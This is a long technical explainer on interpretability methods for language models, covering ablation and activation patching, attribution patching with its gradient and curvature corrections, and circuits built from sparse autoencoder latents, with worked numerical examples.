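| Resample | 1 | What if the neuron had responded to the other prompt? | 2.0 |

All three answers are correct. They differ for the same reason that integrated gradients gives different scores with different baselines.

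Zero is often an unusual value for a component's output. Later layers may rely on the component's average output as a constant, and zero ablation removes that too. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy and used mean ablation, which removes only what varies across the reference dataset. The choice of dataset therefore matters. Every indirect-object sentence repeats one name, so an average over such sentences would still contain the information that a name is repeated. They instead averaged over sentences with three different names, separately for each template to keep the grammar the same. An average can also be an unnatural value. For example, a neuron that is always either 0 or 10 might have a mean of 5, which never occurs.

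Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with one it takes on another input, although the network may never produce that activation together with the others in the run. This is the same operation as patching a corrupted value into a clean run. The score depends on which prompt supplies the replacement, so researchers usually average over many prompts.

### When other components compensate

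Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the heads that normally write the answer, at the same time. They expected this to break the behaviour, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They identified eight of these "backup name movers", some of which had behaved quite differently before the ablation. Ablation alone would therefore make the original name movers look almost irrelevant.

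They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so encourages redundancy. However, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that language models trained without dropout also compensate for ablation. When they ablated one attention layer, a later layer compensated for part of the effect. They also found that late MLP layers normally reduce the probability of the most likely token, which gives the network another way to offset a change.

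One reply is to measure the direct effect on the logits. Path patching can do this, and it did identify the name movers, because it measures what a head writes to the output before other heads have reacted. Another reply is the completeness test that Wang's group designed. If a proposed circuit includes all the parts the model uses, backups included, then removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should have similar effects:

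incompleteness = |F(circuit without K) − F(model without K)|

F is the average logit difference and K is any set of heads in the circuit. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads shows why the test is useful. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's differed by 0.46. But removing a whole class of heads showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, because the full model had backups and the simpler circuit did not. The 26-head circuit did well when K was random or a whole class of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets with an incompleteness of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so even this thorough study missed something.

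Compensation also means that a head's contribution can differ from how much worse the model would be without it. The 5% is the relevant figure for someone who wants to remove an unwanted behaviour.

### Patching a single direction

Since features may be directions instead of whole components, it is natural to patch only along a direction. If v is a direction of length one, patching from prompt A into prompt B gives

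new activation = a_B + (v·a_A − v·a_B) v

and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can change the output through a pathway the model does not normally use.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units with activations (x, 0, x), and the output is 2 × unit 2 + unit 3. Unit 1 varies with the input but connects to nothing, and unit 2 could affect the output but is always zero, so only unit 3 carries the signal. Patching from input 5 into input 1 along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2 changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. The difference in unit 1 between the two inputs has activated unit 2, which makes the direction look like where the network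 stores its input.

The same thing can happen in GPT-2 small. Makelov and colleagues used an optimiser to find a direction in one MLP layer that appeared to encode which name came first in the indirect-object sentences. Patching along it cut the logit difference by 46.7%, but patching the entire MLP layer, which includes that direction, raised it by 8%. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space have no effect on its output. After the researchers deleted the part of the direction in those dimensions, patching cut the logit difference by only 13.5%. Patching along a direction in the residual stream, at a place where the earlier circuit analysis predicted the signal, cut it by 140.7%, and this effect barely fell after the equivalent deletion.

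This finding weakens one of the arguments for causal tracing. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to the kind of weight edit Meng's group used. A successful edit may therefore work by activating an unused pathway, so it is poor evidence that the layer stored the fact. This may also explain why, as Hase and colleagues had observed earlier, such edits work in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored.

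Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They argue that the effects it describes are facts about how networks represent information, and that the deletion test also rejects good directions. Patching along unit 3 of the toy network gives the correct output of 5, but after the deletion it gives only 1.8 if the shortened direction is left unscaled. Rescaling the direction to length one returns the output to 5. The misleading direction gives 2.6 unscaled and 5 rescaled, so the test can't single it out either way. The toy network is an especially hard case for the test because it has only one output.

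They also point out that patching the MLP direction changed at most 4.2% of GPT-2's answers, and interpret this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share the signal, so a patch that removes nearly half the logit difference matters even if it rarely changes an answer by itself. The comparison with the whole layer seems more informative than either argument. The layer may contain no position signal, or two that cancel out, but either way its net contribution to the normal answer was close to zero, so a high attribution score for one direction inside it would be misleading.

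### Corrupting an image

Images have no obvious equivalent of swapping "Eiffel Tower" for "Colosseum". Earlier patching work on vision-language models added noise to the image embeddings. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) introduced semantic image pairs, two natural images that differ in one labelled property. For example, the clean image might show a puppy lying on grass and the corrupted one a goat lying on grass. The model answers a question with two options, such as "Is this person feeling happy or angry?", and the score is the change in the logit difference after patching. In separate runs, they kept the image and corrupted the text by swapping both options for ones from another question.

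The pairs came from three datasets, which cover objects and actions, the states of objects, and facial expressions. The two models combine images and text differently. BLIP has cross-attention heads, which let text tokens attend to a separate set of image patches. LLaVA puts image patches and text tokens into one sequence and uses self-attention.

In BLIP, tests using noise identified only the last MLP layer as important, whereas tests using image pairs also identified the middle layers. Pairs made by using an image generator to edit one property of a photograph gave results very similar to those from natural pairs. Golovanevsky and colleagues prefer image pairs partly because earlier studies also emphasised the middle layers. Those studies are weak support because some of them used noise, and the agreement between natural and generated pairs is better evidence.

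Some heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average on all three datasets. In BLIP, one head scored this high when the image was corrupted, one when the text was, and one in both cases. In LLaVA, seven did in both cases. The BLIP head that scored high in both cases linked words to the matching parts of the image. For "anger", it attended to the mouth. Another BLIP head attended away from the object in question. All seven LLaVA heads had a less specific effect, reducing attention to a few uninformative patches that otherwise receive most of it.

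Patching supports the claim that these heads affect the answer, but the descriptions of what the heads do come from looking at attention maps, which is weaker evidence. The natural pairs are also less exact than token swaps, because two photographs of animals on grass differ in lighting, framing and background as well as in the animal. Golovanevsky and colleagues argue that image encoders are robust to such differences, but the skin-lesion classifier relied on a red tint in the background. With loosely matched pairs, a head that responded to such a tint could score highly and be mistaken for one that recognises the object.

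## Attribution patching and its corrections, 2023 to 2026

Running the model once for each patched component is manageable for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. But on a 1,024-token prompt, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations, counting each neuron once per token (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, *AtP*, 2024), which is too many to patch one at a time. Attribution patching, which Nanda described in *Attribution Patching* (2023), uses a gradient to estimate each patch's effect, for all the patches at once.

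### One gradient for every patch

Hold everything about a prompt fixed except the activation a of one component, and write M(a) for the output metric as a function of that activation. Patching replaces a with a value a′ from another run. With δ = a′ − a, the exact effect is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

A first-order Taylor expansion treats M as a straight line near a (or a flat plane, if a is a vector):

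M(a + δ) ≈ M(a) + ∇M(a) · δ

Subtracting M(a) from both sides leaves the attribution-patching estimate:

estimated effect = ∇M(a) · (a′ − a)

The gradient comes from the run that activation patching would modify, and a′ comes from the other run. Two forward passes and one backward pass are therefore enough to estimate the effect of patching every component. If a′ is zero, the estimate is the negative of gradient × activation.

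Nanda estimated how much less compute attribution patching needs than activation patching on GPT-2 XL. On a prompt of 100 tokens, the model's 1,200 attention heads give 120,000 possible patches, each of which takes a forward pass. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four forward passes, or 30,000 times less compute. Nanda admits that the comparison is a little unfair, because a researcher could patch each head at all positions together and then patch positions separately only for the heads that matter.

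The estimate can be wrong even for a simple function. Suppose M(a) = a² and a is ablated from 1 to 0. The gradient at a = 1 is 2 and δ is −1, so the estimated effect is −2, but the true effect is 0² − 1² = −1. The estimate has the right sign but is twice too large, because the gradient measures only the slope at the start and the curve flattens as a falls. For the opposite patch, from 0 to 1, the gradient at the start is 0, so the estimate is 0 and the component would drop out of the ranking, although its true effect is +1.

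How often this matters depends on the size of the change. In Nanda's tests on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the estimates were good for the outputs of attention heads and most layers, but poor for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer. Transformers rescale the residual stream before using it, so a change is small only relative to the rest of the stream, and replacing the whole stream is never a small change. The first MLP layer in GPT-2 small seems to act as an extension of the word embeddings. Switching from one word to another is a jump between separate points, which a linear approximation captures poorly.

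Nanda recommended using attribution patching to generate hypotheses and exact patching to test the best candidates. False positives then do little harm, because the exact test catches them, but false negatives are more serious, because nobody tests a component that seems unimportant.

### Scoring the connections

To trace a circuit, researchers also need to know which components pass information to which. An edge connects one component's output to a later component's input. A model has far more edges than components, so exact patching soon takes a lot of compute.

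In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied the same formula to edges. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), multiplies the change in the activation that an edge carries by the gradient of the metric with respect to that activation. It averages the absolute value over pairs of prompts and keeps the highest-scoring edges. They compared EAP with ACDC, an earlier algorithm that tests edges by exact patching and removes those with little effect. They used three behaviours whose circuits researchers had already traced by hand: the indirect-object task, completing the documentation of Python functions, and completing a span of years with a later year. EAP matched the known circuits best on two of them, and ACDC on the third.

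EAP beat a method built on the exact effects, which is surprising because its approximation of them was inaccurate. On the Python task, EAP's scores explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects (R² = 0.27) and were on average about twice as large as those effects. When Syed and colleagues gradually moved the activation of one badly overestimated edge from its clean to its corrupted value, the metric rose steeply at first and then levelled off, much as in the a² example.

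The benchmark may explain part of the puzzle, since it scored methods by their agreement with circuits that people had found. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) tested how well circuits reproduce the model's behaviour on their own. The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-traced indirect-object circuit reproduced none of the behaviour. On the year-span task, the equivalent circuit reproduced 51%. Evidently, a circuit that looks nearly complete can fail because a few edges are missing, so EAP's win over ACDC is weaker evidence than it first appears.

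EAP also fails with KL divergence, a popular metric that measures how far the patched model's output probabilities are from the original ones. KL divergence is zero when nothing has changed and can never be negative, so the unpatched run is at a minimum, where the slope is zero in every direction. Every edge then scores zero, just as a did in the patch from 0 to 1. Syed and colleagues avoided the problem by using metrics such as the logit difference.

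### Saturated attention and effects that cancel

Gradients can also be close to zero because of the softmax in an attention head. The head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each position it can attend to, and the softmax turns these comparisons into attention weights that add up to 1. If one token already has nearly all the weight, a small change in the query makes almost no difference to the weights, although a large one might move the attention elsewhere.

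With only two tokens, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid. Suppose the attended token's score is 8 higher than the other's, which gives it an attention weight of 0.9997, and the patch lowers this difference to −2. The sigmoid's slope at 8 is about 0.0003, so a linear estimate predicts that the weight will fall by about 0.003, but it actually falls by 0.88.

Kramár and colleagues fix this by computing the change in attention weights exactly. They combine the patched query with the original keys, recompute the attention weights, and multiply the change by the gradient with respect to those weights. They still use a linear approximation for the rest of the network. They treat keys in a similar way, and correcting all queries and keys takes less extra computation than two forward passes. In Pythia-12B, the largest open research model they tested, many of the components that plain attribution patching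 had wrongly ranked low were queries and keys with large changes in attention.

Kramár and colleagues' other correction, GradDrop, addresses direct and indirect effects that cancel. Suppose a component adds 5 to the metric directly and subtracts 4 through a later layer, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by a quarter, the estimate is 5 − 5 = 0, and the component appears to have no effect. GradDrop repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. When it blocks the layer that carries the −5, the estimate for the component becomes 5. GradDrop averages the absolute values of all these estimates, so the component rises in the ranking.

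Attribution patching with both corrections is called AtP*. Of the two corrections, GradDrop takes more compute because it needs as many backward passes as the model has layers. It also helps less when results are averaged over many prompts, since an effect that cancels on one prompt often doesn't cancel on the next.

*AtP* compared methods by the total compute needed to find the components with the largest true effects, including the exact patches needed to confirm them. Plain attribution patching used less compute than every alternative that didn't use gradients, such as patching components in random order or in blocks, and the corrections usually reduced the number of missed components further. The advantage shrank only somewhat when the two prompts were unrelated texts, so it doesn't seem to depend on closely matched prompts.

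Kramár and colleagues also offer a check for components that the ranking has missed. A researcher sets aside the top-ranked components and patches random subsets of the rest. To estimate the effect of each remaining component, the researcher takes the average effect of the subsets that contain it and subtracts the average effect of those that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on the largest effect that a missed component could have. The check assumes that effects roughly add up, which redundant heads would violate, but it takes far less compute than patching every component individually.

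### Averaging gradients along a path

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* proposes EAP-IG, which is based on integrated gradients. It runs the model at several points on the straight line between the corrupted and clean inputs, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by the change in activation. In the a² example, the gradient averages 1 along the path, which gives the correct effect in both directions. Averaging also avoids the problem of KL divergence's zero gradient, which occurs only at the unpatched end.

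On subject–verb agreement, where the model must choose the verb form that fits the subject, the 250-edge circuits found by EAP-IG and by exact patching both reproduced the model's behaviour well. The 250-edge EAP circuit did poorly, although it overlapped more with the exact-patching circuit than the EAP-IG circuit did. It probably lacked one crucial edge, from the input to the first MLP layer. Nanda had also found the linear estimate unreliable at that layer.

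However, EAP-IG doesn't estimate quite the same quantity as patching one component. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, point out that all the activations move together along its path, so the scores include interactions between components. For example, if M = a × b and both activations are 1, ablating either one alone lowers M by 1, and plain attribution patching estimates both effects correctly. If a and b fall to 0 together, the gradient with respect to each is the value of the other, which averages ½ along the path, so each component receives a score of −½. The scores add up to the effect of removing both components, but neither equals the effect of removing one.

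Integrated gradients can estimate the effect of a single head if only that head changes along the integration path and the others stay fixed, but this requires a separate path for every head. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so taking ten steps for each requires 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 days on one GPU for a single task.

### Replacing the plain gradient

Relevance patching (RelP) is one of two methods from 2025 that multiply the change in activation by something other than the plain gradient. It uses coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. Li and Subramani (2026) note in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that RelP needs only one backward pass, whereas EAP-IG needs one for each point on its path.

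Li and Subramani ran both methods on six tasks in five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The two sets of scores had an average rank correlation of 0.36. When they built a circuit for each task from the top-scoring components, the circuits from the two methods shared 23% of their combined components, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. The choice of method could therefore affect the circuit more than the choice of task. Much of the overlap between tasks consisted of MLP blocks that EAP-IG selected for nearly every task, and ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating a task's own.

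GIM changes the backward pass at the softmax by leaving out the term that accounts for attention moving between tokens. When a head's attention to one token falls, the softmax moves that attention to other tokens, and the output hardly changes if those tokens carry similar information. The plain gradient includes this compensation, which can make an important connection look weak.

Whether GIM improves on plain attribution patching depends on what one wants to estimate. In Zhang and Wang's tests on Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the relative error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. But on the five heads with the largest true effects, it did worse than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. In GPT-2 on the indirect-object task, its error on those heads was 54.7%, compared with 18.1% for plain attribution patching. Exact patching lets the softmax redistribute attention,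 so an estimate that ignores redistribution is likely to miss the measured effect where redistribution is large. GIM's designers built it to find circuits, where a connection may be worth including even if it has a good substitute.

### Curvature as the source of error

Zhang and Wang take the Taylor expansion one term further:

Δ = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the component's activation, and δᵀHδ measures how strongly the metric curves in the direction of the patch. Attribution patching keeps only the first term on the right. When the change is moderate, the curvature term is the largest term it drops.

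They turn this into a reliability score, which compares the omitted curvature term with the estimate itself:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |∇M · δ|)

A score well below 1 means that the estimate is probably safe. A score near 1 means that the error could be as large as the estimate. For M(a) = a² at a = 1, the second derivative is 2, so R = 2 / (2 × 2) = 0.5, and the error is indeed half the size of the estimate. Adding the curvature term gives

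−2 + ½ × 2 × (−1)² = −1

which is exactly the true effect, because a² has no third derivative and the remainder is zero.

Computing the whole Hessian would require far too much compute, but the correction needs only the Hessian-vector product Hδ. Differentiating the gradient in the direction δ gives this product. The correction is exact for a² but may not be for other functions. With M(a) = a³ or a⁵, the same ablation has a true effect of −1. For a³, the correction changes the first-order estimate from −3 to 0, which is closer to the true effect. For a⁵, it changes the estimate from −5 to +5, which is further away.

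The multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps and recomputes the gradient and curvature at the start of each one. For a³ with K = 2, the steps contribute −0.75 and 0, and the error falls from 1 to 0.25. In general, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/K² when the curvature changes smoothly.

The table gives the average error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Zhang and Wang corrupted the factual prompts by replacing one token with a random one.

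| Model | Task | Plain estimate | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M | Indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Indirect object | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Indirect object | 16.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
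| Gemma-2-9B | Factual | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works better on some tasks than others, but model size makes no obvious difference. On the indirect-object task, five steps removed most of the error in every model except Pythia-410M, where a single step overshot badly. On factual prompts, errors stayed at around half the range even after five steps.

Curvature may not fully explain these cases. Integrated gradients along one head's own path should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, but for Pythia-410M on the indirect-object task, the error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. Since more steps didn't reduce the error, some of it probably has another source, such as a difference in how the two calculations treat the patch.

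### Where the curvature comes from

AtP* corrects its attention estimates locally, by recomputing the softmax that the patched query or key feeds into. Zhang and Wang argue that such local corrections miss most of the error, because it arises in later layers. For neurons, they compared the curvature of the activation function, f″(z), with the curvature of the metric across the whole network. The metric's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with ½f″(z)δ² produced errors above 750%.

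For attention heads, the argument is convincing. A head's output enters the residual stream through a linear map, so only later layers can make its effect nonlinear. The evidence for neurons is less clear. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% for neurons patched before their activation function and 4.3% for neurons patched after it. The activation function is the only step between the two, so it appears to cause much of the error. The local correction, as defined, was also a weak baseline. The expression ½f″(z)δ² describes a change in the neuron's activation, and it must be multiplied by the gradient of the metric with respect to that activation to give a change in the metric. Scoring neurons after the activation function, as Kramár and colleagues had already done, is a simple way to reduce the error.

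The correction mattered most for components near the cutoff of a ranking. One layer 4 head in GPT-2 small, part of the circuit that Wang and colleagues had traced, had the seventh-largest true effect on the indirect-object task, at 0.765. Plain attribution patching scored it at 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so a researcher who kept the top 20 heads would have dropped it. Its reliability score was 1.32, a clear sign that this estimate was unreliable. The one-step correction raised the head to 12th, high enough to keep, but its new score of 0.404 was still only about half its true effect.

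The plain estimates were much more accurate for latents. Zhang and Wang scored about 2,500 latents at each of two layers of GPT-2 small, and the estimates had correlations above 0.999 with exact patching. The correction removed more than 80% of the remaining error. Linear estimates work best for small changes, and one latent usually accounts for a small part of the residual stream. This was an easy case, though, because it involved one small model, one task, and a type of sparse autoencoder in which changing one latent doesn't alter which others are selected, as it can in TopK designs.

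The reliability score is a useful but rough warning of bad estimates. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. Most of the score's mistakes involved components with tiny effects, where dividing by an estimate close to zero makes the score erratic. When Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest effects, the score separated good estimates from bad ones almost perfectly in every model they tested.

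### What the correction costs

On a single GPU, attribution patching took 0.4 seconds per prompt for GPT-2 small, and the Hessian correction raised this to 1.1 seconds. For Pythia-2.8B, the times were 3.1 and 8.9 seconds. For the models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, the one-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours, compared with about 25 GPU-days per task for integrated gradients on each head.

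Zhang and Wang also propose correcting only the components with high reliability scores, and report that this captured 97% of the improvement on one task with 28% of the computation. That saving is doubtful for the one-step correction. The reliability score already contains δᵀHδ, so anyone who has computed the score can add the correction with almost no extra computation. The score makes more sense as a way to choose components for slower methods, such as the multi-step correction or an exact patch.

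Zhang and Wang say the correction needs little compute because one Hessian-vector product can serve all the components at once, but a product computed that way also includes the interactions between components. In the example M = a × b, neither activation has any curvature of its own, and the plain estimates of −1 are already correct. The shared product would add ½ to each and make them wrong. To leave the interactions out, one has to compute a separate product for each component.

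Later measurements suggest that this is a serious problem in real models. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) compared the two kinds of curvature in Qwen3-8B on the indirect-object task. With all 1,152 heads included, a typical head's combined interactions with the others were about 77 times as large as its own curvature. On the same model, a Hessian-vector product took about 15 times as long as an exact patch.

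### Learning the error from exact patches

If exact patches take so little computation by comparison, it may be better to run them directly. The obvious way is to patch only the components with the largest estimates. Zhang and colleagues propose Guided-AP, which uses some of the exact patches to correct the estimates for unpatched components.

It relies on a regularity in the errors. On a single prompt, the errors for many components have the same sign, so one constant can improve most of the estimates. For each layer, Guided-AP makes 256 exact measurements:

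1. It ranks the neurons by the size of their estimated effects and patches a sample of 64 drawn evenly from all parts of the ranking.
2. It subtracts each estimate from the measured effect and takes the median of these 64 errors.
3. It patches the 192 remaining neurons with the largest estimates and uses their measured effects.
4. It adds the median error to the estimates for all the other neurons.

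The adjustment uses the median error rather than the mean because a few errors are very large. If five sampled errors were 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90, their median would be 0.03 and their mean about 0.20. Adding 0.20 to every estimate would distort those that were nearly right. The sample also has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the 256 neurons with the largest estimates, the adjustment made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

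They compared the methods on neurons in Gemma-2-9B, a model with 14,336 neurons per layer. These are the results for the indirect-object task, with the total error as a percentage of the total true effect:

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Exact patches for the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| One-step Hessian correction, 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
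| Five-step Hessian correction, 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169.2 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact patching of every neuron | 0% | 125.2 |

The five-step Hessian correction of 256 neurons took longer than exact patching of all 14,336, so there seems to be little reason to use it for neurons in a model of this size. The correction had worked best on attention heads, which are far fewer than neurons and whose effects plain attribution patching estimates less accurately.

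Guided-AP also reduced error in larger models. Compared with using the same amount of time to run exact patches for the largest estimates, it lowered the error by 11% to 24% in Qwen3-14B and by 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B, where 256 measurements cover only 1% of a layer's neurons. These gains are modest in absolute terms because the plain estimates were already within about 2% overall. In Gemma-2-9B, both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so a researcher who only wants a short list gains little from the extra correction.

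Another version of Guided-AP uses errors measured on earlier prompts to correct estimates on new ones. Zhang and colleagues measured the errors of attention heads on 50 prompts and used them to correct the estimate of each head's average effect on 100 new prompts. On factual prompts, this removed 75% to 79% of the error in two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, with no exact patches on the new prompts. On the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52%. The errors had been measured mainly where a head's estimate was large, and were probably not typical of that head.

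They also used the earlier errors to choose which heads to patch exactly on later prompts. When the initial measurements were counted, this helped only in long analyses, if at all. For projects of 1,000 prompts, patching the heads with the largest estimates did better in 108 of 120 comparisons and worse in none.

### Screen, flag and confirm

The evidence supports using the gradient to screen components, flagging the scores that are likely to be wrong, and confirming the important scores by exact patching. Zhang and Wang recommend a similar sequence but end with the Hessian correction. Exact patching is usually the better last step because it measures the effect directly and, according to the timings above, takes less time per component.

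Some components are worth flagging even if their scores are low: queries and keys in heads with saturated attention, the first MLP layer, and any component whose patch replaces a large part of the residual stream. A researcher can compute reliability scores for heads close to the cut-off, where an error is most likely to change the conclusion. Patching random subsets of the remaining components then bounds the size of any effect the screening could have missed. Patching the selected components as a group is also worthwhile, because exact patching of one head can understate its role when others compensate.

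De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, followed this pattern in 13 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models' median accuracy on sums such as "44 + 22" was 87.4% in numerals and 36.4% in English words. To find the neurons involved, de Varda and colleagues used the same problem with plus and minus exchanged as the corrupted prompt, and kept the 1% of neurons with the highest attribution-patching scores on numerals. In 12 of the 13 models, those neurons had higher total scores on the English problems that the model solved than on the ones it got wrong. De Varda and colleagues then patched the selected neurons' activations directly to check that the linear approximation had not produced this result, and the measured effects also predicted which problems the models would solve.

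## Scoring sparse autoencoder latents, 2023 to 2024

The arithmetic neurons that de Varda and colleagues selected help predict which sums a model will solve, but polysemantic neurons are hard to label. Starting in 2023, researchers applied the same scoring methods to sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents, which are usually easier to interpret.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes in one activation vector x, for instance the residual stream at one token. Its encoder multiplies x by a matrix of weights W and adds a constant vector c, which gives one number per latent. A selection rule σ then sets most of these numbers to zero:

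f = σ(Wx + c)

The number that remains for latent i is its activation, fᵢ. The decoder multiplies each activation by that latent's direction vᵢ, a vector of length one, and adds the results to another constant vector b:

x̂ = Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ + b

The output x̂ is the reconstruction of x. An SAE has many more latents than x has numbers, so training has to stop it from using them all at once. The first SAEs for language models used the ReLU as their selection rule and minimised

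‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term measures how bad the reconstruction is, and the second penalises active latents. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. One drawback is that the penalty grows with the size of the activations as well as their number, so it also shrinks the latents that the SAE needs. Two later rules, JumpReLU and TopK, control the number of active latents more directly:

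| Rule | What it keeps | Result for 3.0, 0.4, −1.2 and 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Every positive number | 3.0, 0.4, 0, 2.1 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 | Numbers above the threshold | 3.0, 0, 0, 2.1 |
| TopK, K = 1 | The K largest numbers | 3.0, 0, 0, 0 |

TopK needs no penalty because its rule limits how many latents are active. But whether a latent is active also depends on the other latents' numbers. If the fourth number in the example rose from 2.1 to 3.1, the first latent would switch off even though its own number had not changed.

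*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham et al., 2023) showed that SAEs can find directions that people can interpret, as did Bricken et al. (2023). In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a large commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) recounts that Templeton's group found latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods but none for smaller places such as coffee shops and street intersections. Templeton's group suggested that capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens may take an SAE with a billion latents.

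### Keeping the error term

No SAE reconstructs its input perfectly. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, keep whatever it misses as an error term, ε(x) = x − x̂, and write the activation as

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x)

This equation is exact however good the SAE is, but the error can be large. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs with 32,768 latents each on Pythia-70M, a small six-layer research model. The errors accounted for 1% to 17% of the variance in the activations. Replacing one layer's residual stream with its reconstruction raised the model's loss by 0.24 to 0.58. A rise of 0.58 means that the correct next token typically receives 44% less probability.

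Dropping the reconstruction error would therefore distort any ablation. Suppose an activation adds 2.0 to the logit difference, of which 0.3 comes from latent A, 1.4 from the other latents and 0.3 from the error. Ablating A should lower the logit difference by 0.3. If a researcher gives the model the reconstruction without A, the logit difference falls by 0.6, and A seems twice as important as it is. Keeping the error avoids this, because the new activation is x − fᵢvᵢ, which removes only A's contribution.

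The error term can also have its own attribution score, and a high score suggests that the latents don't account for the behaviour. The drawback of keeping the error term is that anything about A that the SAE failed to capture stays in the activation after the ablation.

### Building a circuit from latents

Marks and colleagues treat every latent and every error term as a component of the model. One of their pairs of prompts is "The teacher" and "The teachers", with log P("are") − log P("is") as the output metric m. Attribution patching gives

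score of latent i = (∇ₓm · vᵢ)(fᵢ′ − fᵢ)

score of the error = ∇ₓm · (ε′ − ε)

where the primes mark values from the other prompt. Adding the error's score to the scores of all the latents gives ∇ₓm · (x′ − x), which is the estimate for the whole activation. The latents and the error therefore divide up that estimate with nothing left over.

Plain gradient scores were accurate for most latents and error terms but too low in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Marks and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over ten points between the two values. For prompts with no natural counterpart, they estimated the effect of setting each component to zero.

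To build the circuit, they first average each component's score over many prompts and keep the components whose average has an absolute value above a threshold. If the prompts follow a template, the same latent at two token positions counts as two components. Otherwise, they add up the latent's scores over all positions.

Then they score the edges between the components they kept. For an upstream component u and a downstream component d,

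edge score = (∂m/∂d)(∂d/∂u)(u′ − u)

If the patch raises u by 2, each unit of u raises d by 0.5, and each unit of d raises the metric by 0.4, the edge scores 0.4 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.4. Some of the effect of one layer's residual stream on the next passes through the attention and MLP blocks in between. Those routes have their own edges, so Marks and colleagues subtract their effects from the score of the edge between the residual streams to avoid counting them twice. A second, lower threshold removes the weak edges.

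### Fewer parts than a circuit of neurons

Marks and colleagues tested the circuits on subject–verb agreement in four kinds of sentence, including ones where a clause separates the subject from its verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like". They replaced every component outside the circuit with its average and measured how much of the model's performance survived. They call this share the circuit's faithfulness, which is a different thing from agreement between individual scores and measured effects:

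circuit faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Here m(nothing) is the metric's value when averages replace all the components. If the metric is 3 for the full model, 2 for the circuit and 0.5 with every component replaced, the circuit's faithfulness is (2 − 0.5)/(3 − 0.5) = 0.6. To measure completeness, they ablate the circuit and compute the same quantity for the rest of the model. The ideal is zero, which would mean the circuit left out nothing the model could use.

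In Pythia-70M, about 100 latents and error terms accounted for most of the performance, whereas it took around 1,500 neurons to account for half. In the published version of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on the larger Gemma-2-2B, where the corresponding figures were about 500 and 50,000. In the completeness tests, ablating a few components of a latent circuit eliminated the models' performance, whereas it took ablating hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma to do the same.

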